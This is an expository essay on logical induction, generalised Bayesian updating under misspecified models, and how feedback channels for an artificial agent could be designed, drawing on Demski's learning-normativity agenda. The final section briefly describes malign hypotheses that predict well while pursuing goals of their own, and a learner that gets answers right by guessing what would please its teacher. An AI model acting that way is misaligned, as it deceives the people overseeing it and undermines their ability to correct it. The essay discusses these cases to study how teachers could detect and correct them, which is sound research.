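A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a single value. The proof reuses the trader from the earlier argument about the martingale condition, who bought at 40 cents or less and sold at 60 cents or more. That trader is now one of the programs the inductor faces, and it would profit without end if the price kept swinging between the two levels. It can wait for the swings without predicting them. The list of traders includes a program for every pair of levels, so no one has to guess the right pair in advance.

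The full proof also requires the trader to phase in its orders gradually as the price passes each level, to satisfy the continuity rule, and to hold no more than one share at a time. Without this cap, a trader could buy 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. Its possible losses would then have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. With the cap, the trader can lose no more than the price of one share, while its profits grow without limit. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price must settle.

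The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they give credence 1 to every theorem and obey the probability axioms for all other sentences. A program could reach credence 1 in every theorem by waiting for the proofs, but logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to prove it for the nth input is to run the program, which may finish long after day n. Even so, for all n beyond some point, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the underpriced sentences and collecting the payouts as the runs finished.

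A similar argument gives the credence of 0.1 for remote digits of π. If the nth sentence in a series is the claim that a certain digit is 7, the digit is much too remote to calculate by day n, and no efficient method picks out the 7s, then the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept dropping to 6 cents, a trader could buy at that price and make an average of 4 cents a share. The trader again limits the number of shares it holds, this time by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones.

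### Calibration and feedback

Calibration means that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. Logical inductors are calibrated on any efficiently generated series of decidable sentences, provided the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges. If it converged to 70%, a trader could sell each of them for 80 cents and pay out an average of 70 cents.

When the proportion of true sentences doesn't settle, the inductor's record can look terrible even if its prices are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster all state that the same extremely remote digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But if the cluster of a million turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the next cluster, of ten million, turns out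 to be false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the record will keep coming back to the right value.

The guarantee is stronger when feedback arrives between predictions. If the predictions are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out how each one turned out before the next is due, the average difference between the inductor's prices and the truth goes to zero, even if the proportion of true sentences never converges. In the cluster example, this covers predictions about one sentence from each cluster if they are spaced widely enough, but not ten million predictions made while the same digit is unknown, even if all the answers arrive later.

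### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor comes to satisfy the martingale condition approximately for efficiently generated series of sentences. One might hope for a stronger condition, that its current credence in φ is at least 0.5 on the supposition that its later credence in φ will be above 0.5. This condition has the same form as Dorst's Trust, with a later credence in place of the one the evidence supports.

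The strong form fails for a sentence that refers to the later credence. Let φ be "my credence in φ next year will be below 0.5". If next year's credence will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor should now give φ a credence near 0 instead of deferring to the later credence.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker principle that replaces the sharp supposition with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that is 0 if next year's credence is 0.5 or less, rises steadily as the credence goes from 0.5 to 0.51, and is 1 above that. Write φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The principle requires that, approximately,

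expected value of (φ × w) ≥ 0.5 × expected value of w.

For an ordinary sentence, this means the inductor trusts its later credences. For the self-referential one, the left side is zero, because φ is false whenever w is positive. The inequality still holds, because the inductor expects next year's credence to be so close to 0.5 that w is almost certain to be near zero too. (Strictly, the theorem concerns a series of such sentences and holds only in the long run.) The inductor can therefore trust its later credences in general without accepting a conclusion it can already rule out.

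### What "eventually" leaves open

All these guarantees concern the long run. If every price in a logical inductor were set to zero on day 23 and restored on day 24, it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore never rules out the beliefs an agent holds on a particular day. The Dutch book arguments for coherence are more demanding, since they can show that credences held at a single moment are incoherent.

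There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. A provable sentence would pass every check until we found its proof, while an unprovable one would eventually fail because its price settles below $1. No such program can exist for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, because no program can decide which sentences the theory proves.

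The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. It runs a growing list of all possible traders and finds each day's prices by brute force. It can't be directed to particular questions, so someone who wanted its probability for one conjecture would have to wait while it processed everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal and leave open whether practical methods could imitate it.

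A logical inductor can become more confident of a hypothesis when its traders find a new pattern in old data. It could therefore become more confident of general relativity because of Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, without having to treat his calculation as an observation. But it finds such patterns only by running through every efficient program, so the theory doesn't describe how Einstein thought of general relativity.

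### Sentences that no proof will settle

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor that receives the theorems of Peano arithmetic learns to assign a low probability to a contradiction in proofs up to any length a program could specify. However, its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1.

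The credence cannot go to zero, because another trader would exploit it. This trader buys one share of the sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, it would buy an unlimited number of shares, and no proof would ever rule out the worlds in which they all pay. The same reasoning, applied to the negation, shows that the credence cannot go to 1.

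This argument does not determine where between 0 and 1 the credence should settle. Traders enforce some relations between undecidable sentences. If "A or B" has been proved, for instance, a trader can profit by buying both A and B whenever they cost less than $1 together, even if neither will ever be proved. Beyond such relations, the credence depends on which traders come early in the inductor's list and how much weight they have. One inductor might settle at 0.9 on the consistency of arithmetic and another at 0.6, and no proof will ever cost either of them money. Neither has a reason to defer to the other, even if the other has been running for far longer. The traders' weights act much like an orthodox Bayesian's prior, and a designer could also influence the inductor's credences by adding traders to the list.

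An agent that held a logical inductor's limiting credences from the first day and never changed them would not meet the criterion, even though those credences are perfectly coherent. Take an infinite list of sentences whose truth values the axioms don't constrain. Each day a trader reads the prices and extends a long conjunction by the next sentence or its negation, whichever makes the conjunction cheaper. The price at least halves every day, so buying one share of each conjunction costs at most $1 in total. There is always a plausible world in which every conjunction so far is true, and in that world n shares are worth n dollars. Roughly speaking (the continuity rule requires some smoothing), the trader therefore exploits the agent. A logical inductor avoids this because it takes the trader's rule into account and raises the price of the next conjunction in time.

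This example is an objection to the criterion as a test of a finished set of beliefs, because it wrongly rejects the limiting credences, whose only fault is that they do not respond to traders. The criterion makes better sense as a test of how an agent revises its beliefs. But the trader in this example never collects its gains, which exist only in worlds that nobody will ever confirm, and it is not obvious that an agent should fear losses of that kind.

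### From prices to choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for agents that make decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices and estimates the reward from each one before receiving it. The competing programs, which they call hypotheses, recommend an option and promise a certain reward. Roughly, a rational agent must not keep overestimating its rewards, and must keep testing any efficient hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects, unless the rewards from following that hypothesis have repeatedly fallen short of what it promised.

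Suppose the agent chooses each day between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π, a different one each day, is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents. Since this is more than 5 cents, the agent has to try the ticket. The tickets pay 10 cents on average, which is more than promised, so the agent learns to prefer them. Another hypothesis promises 20 cents for the same ticket. Its shortfall grows by an average of 10 cents with every test, and the agent may eventually ignore it.

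The agent learns from rewards, so the theory does not need a list of proofs. This suits an agent that has to act, and the theory covers games in which the other players try to predict what the agent will do. But the feedback is narrower than a logical inductor's. A deductive process supplies theorems whatever the inductor's prices are, whereas this agent finds out what a ticket pays only when it takes one.

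## 2016 to 2026: statistical updating from losses and predictions

A logical inductor can do well even if none of its traders is right about everything. The usual guarantees for conditionalisation are more fragile because they assume realisability, which requires the true process to be among the hypotheses given positive prior probability. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that produced the data, and they expect most of their models to be misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that collecting more data does not generally help. More data reduces the influence of a poor prior, but it does not add the true process to the model's hypotheses.

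### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The person who was certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when it was in fact fair, had a misspecified model. Each head doubles the odds of the 2/3 hypothesis against the 1/3 hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds,

log odds = (heads − tails) × ln 2.

With a fair coin, heads minus tails is a random walk whose typical distance from zero after n tosses is about √n. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is not unusual, and it gives odds of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to 1. After that many tosses, there is a 93% chance that the person is at least 99.9% sure of one of the hypotheses, although both are false and equally far from the truth. Eventually the lead reverses, and the person becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis.

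If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior settles on the 2/3 hypothesis. In general, it tends towards the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. Settling can take many tosses. After 50 tosses of the 60% coin, there is still about a one in ten chance that heads do not outnumber tails.

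The same happens with whole statistical models. According to *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020), when two models are equally wrong, the posterior probability of one ends up near 0 or 1, more or less at random. As a remedy, the paper studies resampling the data with replacement many times and averaging the resulting posteriors. When heads lead by 100 after 10,000 tosses, this gives the 2/3 hypothesis a probability of about 0.84 instead of near certainty. The averaged probability still changes with the lead, but it is near 0 or 1 much less often.

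### From a consistency requirement to an exponential

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013, journal version 2016), Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a way of updating that needs no likelihood. The statistician instead supplies a loss function, which scores how badly each hypothesis θ does on each observation. The aim is to find the θ with the smallest average loss in the long run. Some θ can do best even when no hypothesis is true, so it makes sense to have prior opinions about which θ does best.

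They require the posterior to be the same whether the statistician takes the data all together or one piece after another. A short argument shows where this leads. Suppose an update multiplies the prior weight of θ by a factor g that depends only on its loss, with g(0) = 1, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If θ has loss a on the first observation and b on the second, updating in sequence multiplies its weight by g(a) × g(b), and updating on both together multiplies it by g(a + b). So we need

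g(a + b) = g(a) × g(b),

and the only continuous functions with this property are exponentials (apart from zero). A larger loss should count against θ, so

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × loss(θ)),

where loss(θ) is the total over all the data and w is a positive number, often called the learning rate.

Bissiri and colleagues reach the same formula by treating the posterior as something the statistician chooses. Out of all distributions ν over the hypotheses, they choose the one that minimises

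w × (average loss under ν) + Σ ν(θ) ln(ν(θ)/prior(θ)).

The second term is the relative entropy of ν from the prior, which is zero if ν equals the prior and grows as ν moves away from it. The whole expression equals the relative entropy of ν from the exponential posterior plus a constant, so the exponential posterior minimizes it. They also prove that, within a broad family of penalties, only relative entropy meets the consistency requirement. If the loss is minus the logarithm of a likelihood and w is 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the formula is Bayes' theorem.

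Suppose a passenger wants to know how long a bus journey usually takes and considers 10, 20 and 30 minutes equally likely. The passenger has no model of breakdowns, so sets the loss for each error to its size in minutes, up to a maximum of 15. Five journeys take 12, 18, 19, 22 and 90 minutes.

| Usual journey | Total loss | Posterior if w = 0.01 | Posterior if w = 0.1 | Posterior if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
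| 10 minutes | 46 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 20 minutes | 28 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 30 minutes | 61 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The 90-minute journey gives every hypothesis the same loss of 15, so it does not change the posterior, and a 900-minute journey would not either. Squared error would have favoured 30 minutes, because the breakdown raises the average to 32. The capped loss does not correspond to any likelihood. The factor exp(−w × loss) never falls below exp(−15w), however long the journey, so the factors cannot be rescaled into probabilities of journey times that add up to 1.

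Bissiri and colleagues consider input that is not data in the usual sense, such as an expert's statement that θ is close to 0. A statistician who doesn't know how probable this statement was can still give each θ a loss of θ² and update. The arithmetic is the same as for Pearl's virtual evidence, with exp(−w × loss) in place of the likelihoods, so the strength of the statement depends entirely on w.

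### Choosing w

The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes the scale of a likelihood, but a loss has no natural scale. If the passenger measured errors in seconds instead of minutes, every loss would be 60 times larger, and keeping the same w would produce a far more confident posterior.

One common approach is to choose w so that the spread of the posterior matches how much estimates would vary between repeated samples. Suppose a statistician assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. With a flat prior and 100 measurements, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, but averages of 100 such measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2. Setting w to 1/4 raises the posterior's standard deviation to 0.2. Jewson warns that when a model has several parameters, a single w cannot in general correct the spread for all of them.

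Bissiri and colleagues describe several other methods and decline to recommend one. One method is to judge how many observations the prior is worth and weight the data accordingly. Another chooses w so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives the same w as a normal likelihood would. New methods keep appearing, such as the one in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026). According to *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025), the existing methods differ because they serve different goals. Comparing the data with data simulated from the posterior does not always identify a suitable w, and *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that such checks can be degenerate in Gaussian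 models.

The technical disagreement stems from one about what the posterior means. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that anyone who updates this way must be prepared to offer bets at the resulting odds, like any other Bayesian, and that w must be set with this in mind. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, deny that the posterior is generally a set of beliefs. They prove that it is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is minus the logarithm of a likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Plain absolute error meets this condition if observations can be any real number, but the passenger's capped loss does not.

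When a loss fails the test, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the posterior as a rule for choosing among actions at random, and w as part of the chooser's preferences. The passenger's 0.83 would then mean planning for a 20-minute journey 83% of the time. They point out, however, that someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise, and would plan for 20 minutes every time. A spread-out posterior is optimal only for someone with other preferences, such as a dislike of moving too far from a default.

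They seem right that the consistency requirement is not enough to make the posterior a set of credences. Every value of w satisfies it, but 0.39 and 0.83 cannot both be the passenger's fair price for the same $1 bet. Something else has to connect the numbers to bets, and choosing a loss function does not make that connection.

### Weighting the evidence against the coin

The coin-watcher's credences keep swinging even with a smaller w. The log odds become w × (heads − tails) × ln 2, which is the same random walk with shorter steps. If w is 0.1, the credences take about 100 times as many tosses to become equally extreme as they do when w is 1, but they still never settle.

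Dividing the total loss by the number of tosses does stop the swings. The log odds are then

((heads − tails)/n) × ln 2,

and for a fair coin this goes to zero, so the credence in each hypothesis returns to 1/2. With a lead of 100 after 10,000 tosses, the credence in the leading hypothesis is only 0.502.

But this update is no longer consistent over time. Two heads treated as one data set give the 2/3 hypothesis odds of 2:1, while two heads treated as separate data sets give 4:1. If the person recalculates from all the data after each toss, a first head raises their credence in the 2/3 hypothesis to 2/3. A second head then leaves it at 2/3, while a tail instead lowers it to 1/2. After the first head, the credence can therefore fall but not rise, which violates the martingale condition. Even an observation that both hypotheses make equally likely would move the credence back towards the prior,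 because it increases n.

When one of the hypotheses is true, the method also prevents the person from becoming confident in it. If the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, the odds settle at 2^(1/3), about 1.26, which gives the true hypothesis a credence of only about 0.56. The general formula in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total loss by λ/n, and a compromise is to let λ grow slowly with n. If λ is the fourth root of n, it is 10 after 10,000 tosses. A fair coin with a lead of 100 then gives a credence of 0.52, and a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time gives the true hypothesis a credence of about 0.91. As n grows, the first credence approaches 0.5 and the second approaches 1, but two updates in sequence still give a different result from one update on all the data.

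### Easy points in a regression

A fixed w below 1 can help when one hypothesis really is better than the others. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, whose journal version appeared in 2017, tested this by simulation. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 variables, of which only the first four mattered:

Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

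The statistical model allowed any number of variables from 0 to 50 and assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. In one experiment this assumption was true, and the variance was 1/40. In the other, each data point had an equal chance of being "easy", with every X and Y exactly zero, or having noise with a variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the best hypothesis in the model was the same in both experiments.

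Standard Bayesian updating did very well when the model was correct. With the easy points included, it favoured models with far too many variables, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. Its estimates of its own accuracy were also too high. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the model allowed 100 variables instead of 50.

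Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses w from the data. It tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and measures how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior predicts the next point on average. It then uses the w with the smallest total prediction loss. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. In a related example with 100 data points, it chose a w of about 0.4.

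A more orthodox Bayesian method, which chooses w by how well the whole posterior predicts the data, failed badly because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict well. In the coin example, an equal mixture of the 1/3 and 2/3 hypotheses gives heads probability 1/2, which is exactly right, though both hypotheses are wrong. In the regression, the posterior likewise mixed complicated hypotheses that were poor individually but together gave the data high probability, so testing the mixture revealed little wrong. SafeBayes tests the hypotheses one at a time, so it detects the problem and lowers w.

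The authors call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Changing the prior usually made no difference, though one standard prior worked well until the authors increased the share of easy points. The experiments show that a small, ordinary-looking error in a model can do serious damage, but they do not support routinely lowering w.

### Scoring the mixture

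McLatchie and colleagues use the mixture that caused the trouble in the regression. The exponential posterior minimises the average of the hypotheses' losses, whereas their predictively oriented posterior minimises the loss of the hypotheses' averaged forecast. Both objectives include a relative-entropy penalty for departing from the prior.

For the coin, suppose the posterior gives weight q to the 2/3 hypothesis and 1 − q to the 1/3 hypothesis. The averaged forecast for heads is then 1/3 + q/3. With plenty of data the penalty hardly matters, and the best q makes the forecast match the observed frequency of heads, if any q can. The table shows the long-run weight on the 2/3 hypothesis, starting from equal weights.

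| True chance of heads | Bayes, or any fixed w | Total loss divided by n | Predictively oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Never settles | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |

The predictively oriented posterior becomes certain of the true hypothesis if the coin is fair or lands heads 2/3 of the time. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, it forecasts heads with probability 0.6, whereas Bayesian updating ends up forecasting 2/3. McLatchie and colleagues think the predictively oriented posterior fits scientific practice better than one that always narrows to one value. For example, measurements of the universe's expansion disagree with the rate the standard cosmological model predicts, and more measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in any version of the model.

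However, the 0.80 is the hypothesis's share in a good forecast, not a credence that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and it would be a poor guide to betting on whether the hypothesis is true. The method also gives up consistency over time, because the old posterior and the latest observation are not enough to calculate the new posterior. The posterior is also hard to compute, because the weight of each hypothesis depends on the weights of all the others. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that avoids this circularity and works with a much wider range of standard sampling methods.

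### Starting from a predictive rule

In Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, the starting point is a rule for predicting the next observation, and no prior over hypotheses is needed. They reason that a person is uncertain about a coin's long-run frequency of heads only because most of the tosses are missing. Anyone who had seen them all could simply count. So the person fills in the missing tosses by simulation:

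1. Predict the next toss from the data so far, and draw a result at random with that probability.
2. Add the result to the data as if it were real, and update the prediction.
3. Continue until the frequency of heads has practically stopped changing, and write it down.
4. Go back to the real data and repeat the whole process many times.

The spread of the recorded frequencies is the martingale posterior. Suppose the real data are 6 heads in 10 tosses, and the rule predicts heads with a probability equal to the proportion of heads so far. The first simulated toss is heads with probability 0.6. The next prediction is then 7/11 after a head or 6/11 after a tail, and

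0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

The recorded frequencies average 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Simulated tosses contain no information about the coin, so they should spread the answer out without shifting it on average, and the martingale condition ensures this. Here a statistician builds the condition into the predictive rule as a requirement, whereas in the betting arguments it was a conclusion about rational credences.

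A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 connects the method to ordinary Bayesian inference. If the predictive rule comes from a prior and a likelihood, the simulation reproduces the Bayesian posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with 10 draws from a normal distribution. They simulated 1,000 further draws in each run, and the resulting estimates had almost exactly the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives. Other predictive rules produce posteriors that no prior and likelihood would.

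To gain this freedom, Fong and colleagues give up the usual consistency of belief updating, and with it the assumption that the order of observations never matters. Instead, they require every future observation to have the same predictive distribution given the data so far.

The method handles the fair coin well. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the simulated frequencies cluster around 0.505 with a standard deviation of 0.005. But this is because the rule never restricted the frequency to 1/3 or 2/3, and a Bayesian with a prior spread over all frequencies would get nearly the same answer. McLatchie and colleagues note that a martingale posterior also narrows around a single best-fitting value if the statistician uses the simulated data to fit a misspecified model.

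*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes the approach as "prior-free", meaning that nobody specifies a prior on the model's parameters, and lists recent extensions to time series and mixture models. The predictive rule still contains assumptions, some of them strong. After three heads in three tosses, the rule used above predicts heads with probability 1, so every simulated toss is a head and the person becomes certain that the coin will never land tails. With continuous data, the same rule would exclude every value not yet seen, so Fong and colleagues recommend smoother rules.

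### Partial trust in an input

The learning rate sets how far an input moves a person's beliefs, which is a different matter from how probable the input is. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, gives axioms for this kind of trust. An update takes a belief state, an input and a degree of trust, and returns a new belief state. The main requirements are that

- an input with no trust changes nothing;
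- after an input with full trust, the same input again changes nothing further;
- beliefs change smoothly as trust increases, and a high-trust update can always start with a low-trust one;
- two independent inputs with the same content have the same effect as one input with their combined trust.

Suppose someone has credence 0.2 that the landlord will sell the building, and a neighbour says he will. One way to give the neighbour a trust of 0.5 is to move halfway from the old credences to those given by conditionalising on his claim. The credence in a sale rises to 0.6. A second, independent neighbour with the same trust raises it to 0.8, the same result as a single neighbour with a trust of 0.75. In general, trusts of s and t combine to s + t − st. The inputs must be independent, because otherwise Garber's ten identical glances at a cloth would count as ten inputs.

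On this account, Jeffrey's rule is an update with full trust. When the person looking at the cloth sets their credence in green to 0.70, the new credence does not depend on the earlier 0.30, and repeating the update changes nothing. The person accepts the input completely, even though it leaves the colour uncertain. This is a helpful way to put Carnap's objection.

Richardson shows that one natural family of updates satisfying the axioms has the form prior × exp(−β × V), where V is a penalty on each possibility and β is the degree of trust. Bissiri and colleagues use the same formula with different letters. These updates give the same result in any order and can be undone unless β is infinite.

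He also proves that, for positive penalties, these updates are exactly the Bayesian ones with positive likelihoods. Each factor exp(−β × V) lies between 0 and 1, so it can always serve as the probability of some event, such as the arrival of a certain message. This is consistent with McAlinn and Takanashi's theorem because they also require the factors for all the possible data to form a proper probability distribution under each hypothesis. The passenger's update can therefore be Bayesian with respect to an invented message, though not with respect to the journey times.

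The axioms do not determine how much trust an input deserves, and Richardson leaves this question open. Sometimes one can calculate it from a model of the source. Suppose a heating system estimates that a room is at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 23. The Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, moves the estimate 4/(4 + 1) of the way towards the reading, to 22.4 degrees. This minimises the expected squared error if the two variances are right.

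How much influence data should have does not always depend mainly on its accuracy. Richardson's example is a program that learns to screen job applications from a company's past hiring decisions. Even if the records of those decisions are perfectly accurate, managers who want to stop discriminating have good reason to give the records little influence over what the program learns.

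## 2020 to 2026: choosing an artificial agent's feedback channels

The managers had to decide how much one set of records could change the hiring program's beliefs. The designer of an artificial agent makes the same decision about every feedback channel, which is any way that something outside the agent's current beliefs can change them. The orthodox Bayesian design has one channel, a stream of data that the agent treats as certain.

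### One stream of certain bits

The case for this design is mostly practical. A robot's camera may be dirty and its cable faulty, but some definite sequence of bits reaches the main program. If the program takes those bits as certain and infers everything else, it can learn that the camera is dirty and discount its images. Engineers handle faults inside the main program at a lower level, for instance by repeating each computation on separate hardware, so the program doesn't have to reason about them.

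Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an exact form of this design. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the stream. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed a different bit. Suppose there were only three programs: one of 4 bits that prints 0 forever, one of 6 bits that alternates 0 and 1, and one of 7 bits that repeats 0, 0, 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, and all three print 0 first. The first and third print 0 again, so the probability that the second bit is 0 is 9/11, or about 0.82. If the second bit is 1, only the alternating program remains.

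Solomonoff induction has a guarantee about its total log loss, where the log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. If a computable rule for predicting the stream takes k bits to write down, the total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that rule's by at most about k bits, because the rule has a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ in the mixture. Over a million predictions, a rule of 1,000 bits can therefore beat it by only about 0.001 bits per prediction. The bound holds whether or not the rule is true, so it does not depend on realisability. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but it provides a standard for computable methods.

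AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every way of acting up to some horizon, averages the total reward that the surviving programs predict for each, and takes the first step of the one with the highest average. A teacher can influence AIXI only through the stream of observations and rewards. If the teacher types "you are thinking about this the wrong way", AIXI receives the message as more bits, which affect its choices only if they help it forecast later observations and rewards.

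### What the guarantee leaves out

A Bayesian agent can update on any proposition, including one about its own hypotheses. But Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) points out that the guarantee on loss covers only predictions of sense data. Suppose a teacher examines the code of one hypothesis, A, and finds it malign, meaning it predicts well for now but pursues a goal of its own. The teacher rules A out, and the agent conditionalises.

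| Hypothesis | Before | After the teacher rules out A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, whose code begins like A's | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C, which is unrelated | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The warning has made B more probable, although B shares much of its code with A and may well share the fault. The arithmetic is correct, since the agent had no beliefs about which programs tend to be malign together. But to make this agent safe, a teacher would have to find every malign program individually.

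Demski's other objection concerns the order in which information arrives. Suppose bit n of a sequence is 1 if the nth sentence of arithmetic is true and 0 if it is false. A theorem prover reveals the bits as it finds proofs, so bit 900 may arrive before bit 2. The agent can condition on each bit, but its hypotheses are programs that print the whole sequence, and no program can print a complete sequence that agrees with every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Solomonoff induction gives all such sequences together a probability of zero, so it predicts the bits badly, even though a slightly faster copy of the same theorem prover could predict each one just before it arrives.

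A designer can repair this by putting the verdicts in the stream in order of arrival, each with the number of its sentence. The theorem prover is then a short program that prints the stream, and the guarantee applies again. However, the guarantee covers only the accuracy of each prediction when its verdict arrives. A predictor could keep a sentence's probability at 0.5 for a year, raise it to 1 just before the proof appeared, and receive an excellent score. Its predictions would not have helped anyone who had to rely on the sentence during that year. Logical induction is more demanding in this respect, because traders can exploit a bad price on any day.

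### Letting a teacher supply virtual evidence

In 2020 Demski presented the dispute about boundaries as an imaginary conversation between Jeffrey and an orthodox Bayesian who designs AI. The designer says that nobody would deliberately build a machine with uncertain observations. Jeffrey answers that uncertainty could be useful even inside the machine. Instead of repeating every computation a fixed number of times, the machine could attach a degree of confidence to each result and repeat only those that matter. The designer replies that a clean boundary is good engineering because it lets the machine reason explicitly about what its observations mean. The designer adds that a camera produces likelihood ratios only if someone builds it to, and in that case the camera is the boundary.

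Demski's Jeffrey concedes this last point, but he still objects to letting only a special class of "sensory" propositions start a change in the machine's beliefs. A machine that cannot foresee the results of its own calculations learns from them too, so the class has no clear boundary. Once designers accept this, he argues, they might as well let a teacher supply virtual evidence, a bare likelihood ratio, about any proposition. Suppose a program gives an approach to a conjecture a 50% chance of succeeding. An experienced mathematician thinks a failing approach would be four times as likely to look like this as a successful one. The program multiplies its 1:1 odds by 1:4 and lowers its probability to 20%.

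The designer could instead treat the mathematician's remark as an ordinary event, as the forum reader treated the neighbour's telephone call. But the program would then need likelihoods, specified in advance, for every abstract comment a teacher might make. The designer in the dialogue still hopes for a fully Bayesian treatment of mathematical uncertainty but admits not having one.

Every machine has a boundary, so its designer must choose what may cross it. Virtual evidence lets more across, but a program that multiplies its odds by whatever ratio the teacher enters cannot detect that the teacher is careless.

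### What a teacher should be able to correct

Demski addressed this problem later in 2020 with a research agenda called learning normativity. Its main example is learning a language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, the known rules have exceptions, and everyone makes mistakes. Yet children learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, and some end up writing better than their teachers. Demski asks what an artificial learner would need to do the same. The table applies the main requirements to a program that learns English from a teacher's corrections.

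| Requirement | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Uncertain feedback | The teacher can mark a sentence as 80% likely to be wrong |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The program can work out that the teacher was following American usage, and read the old corrections differently |
| No perfect loss function | No score, such as the number of corrections, has to be the final measure of good English |
| Learning at all levels | The teacher can correct the program's English, its way of learning English from corrections, and its way of judging such methods |
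| Sharing between levels | A lesson such as "prefer simple explanations" carries over from one level to the rest |
| Process-level feedback | The teacher can object that the program got a sentence right only by guessing what would please the teacher |
| Whole-process feedback | The part of the program that handles such objections is open to them too |
| Learned generalisation | After a few objections, the program avoids similar reasoning elsewhere |

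Demski's argument for taking these together starts from the difficulty of writing a perfect loss function. A designer might instead have the program learn what people value, but that requires a rule for learning values, which may also be wrong. Having the program learn that rule moves the same problem up a level, and this repeats without end. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so the program has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

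The simplest way to arrange process-level feedback is to have one set of hypotheses predict data and a second set predict which of the first are malign. *Four Motivations* rejects this because nobody can then correct the second set, which is just as likely to be malign. Demski wants hypotheses that evaluate one another and themselves. An observation would then change a hypothesis's weight both through the likelihoods and by changing the weights of the hypotheses that evaluate it. Demski suspects that any such scheme must violate Bayes' rule and says it is unclear how one should work.

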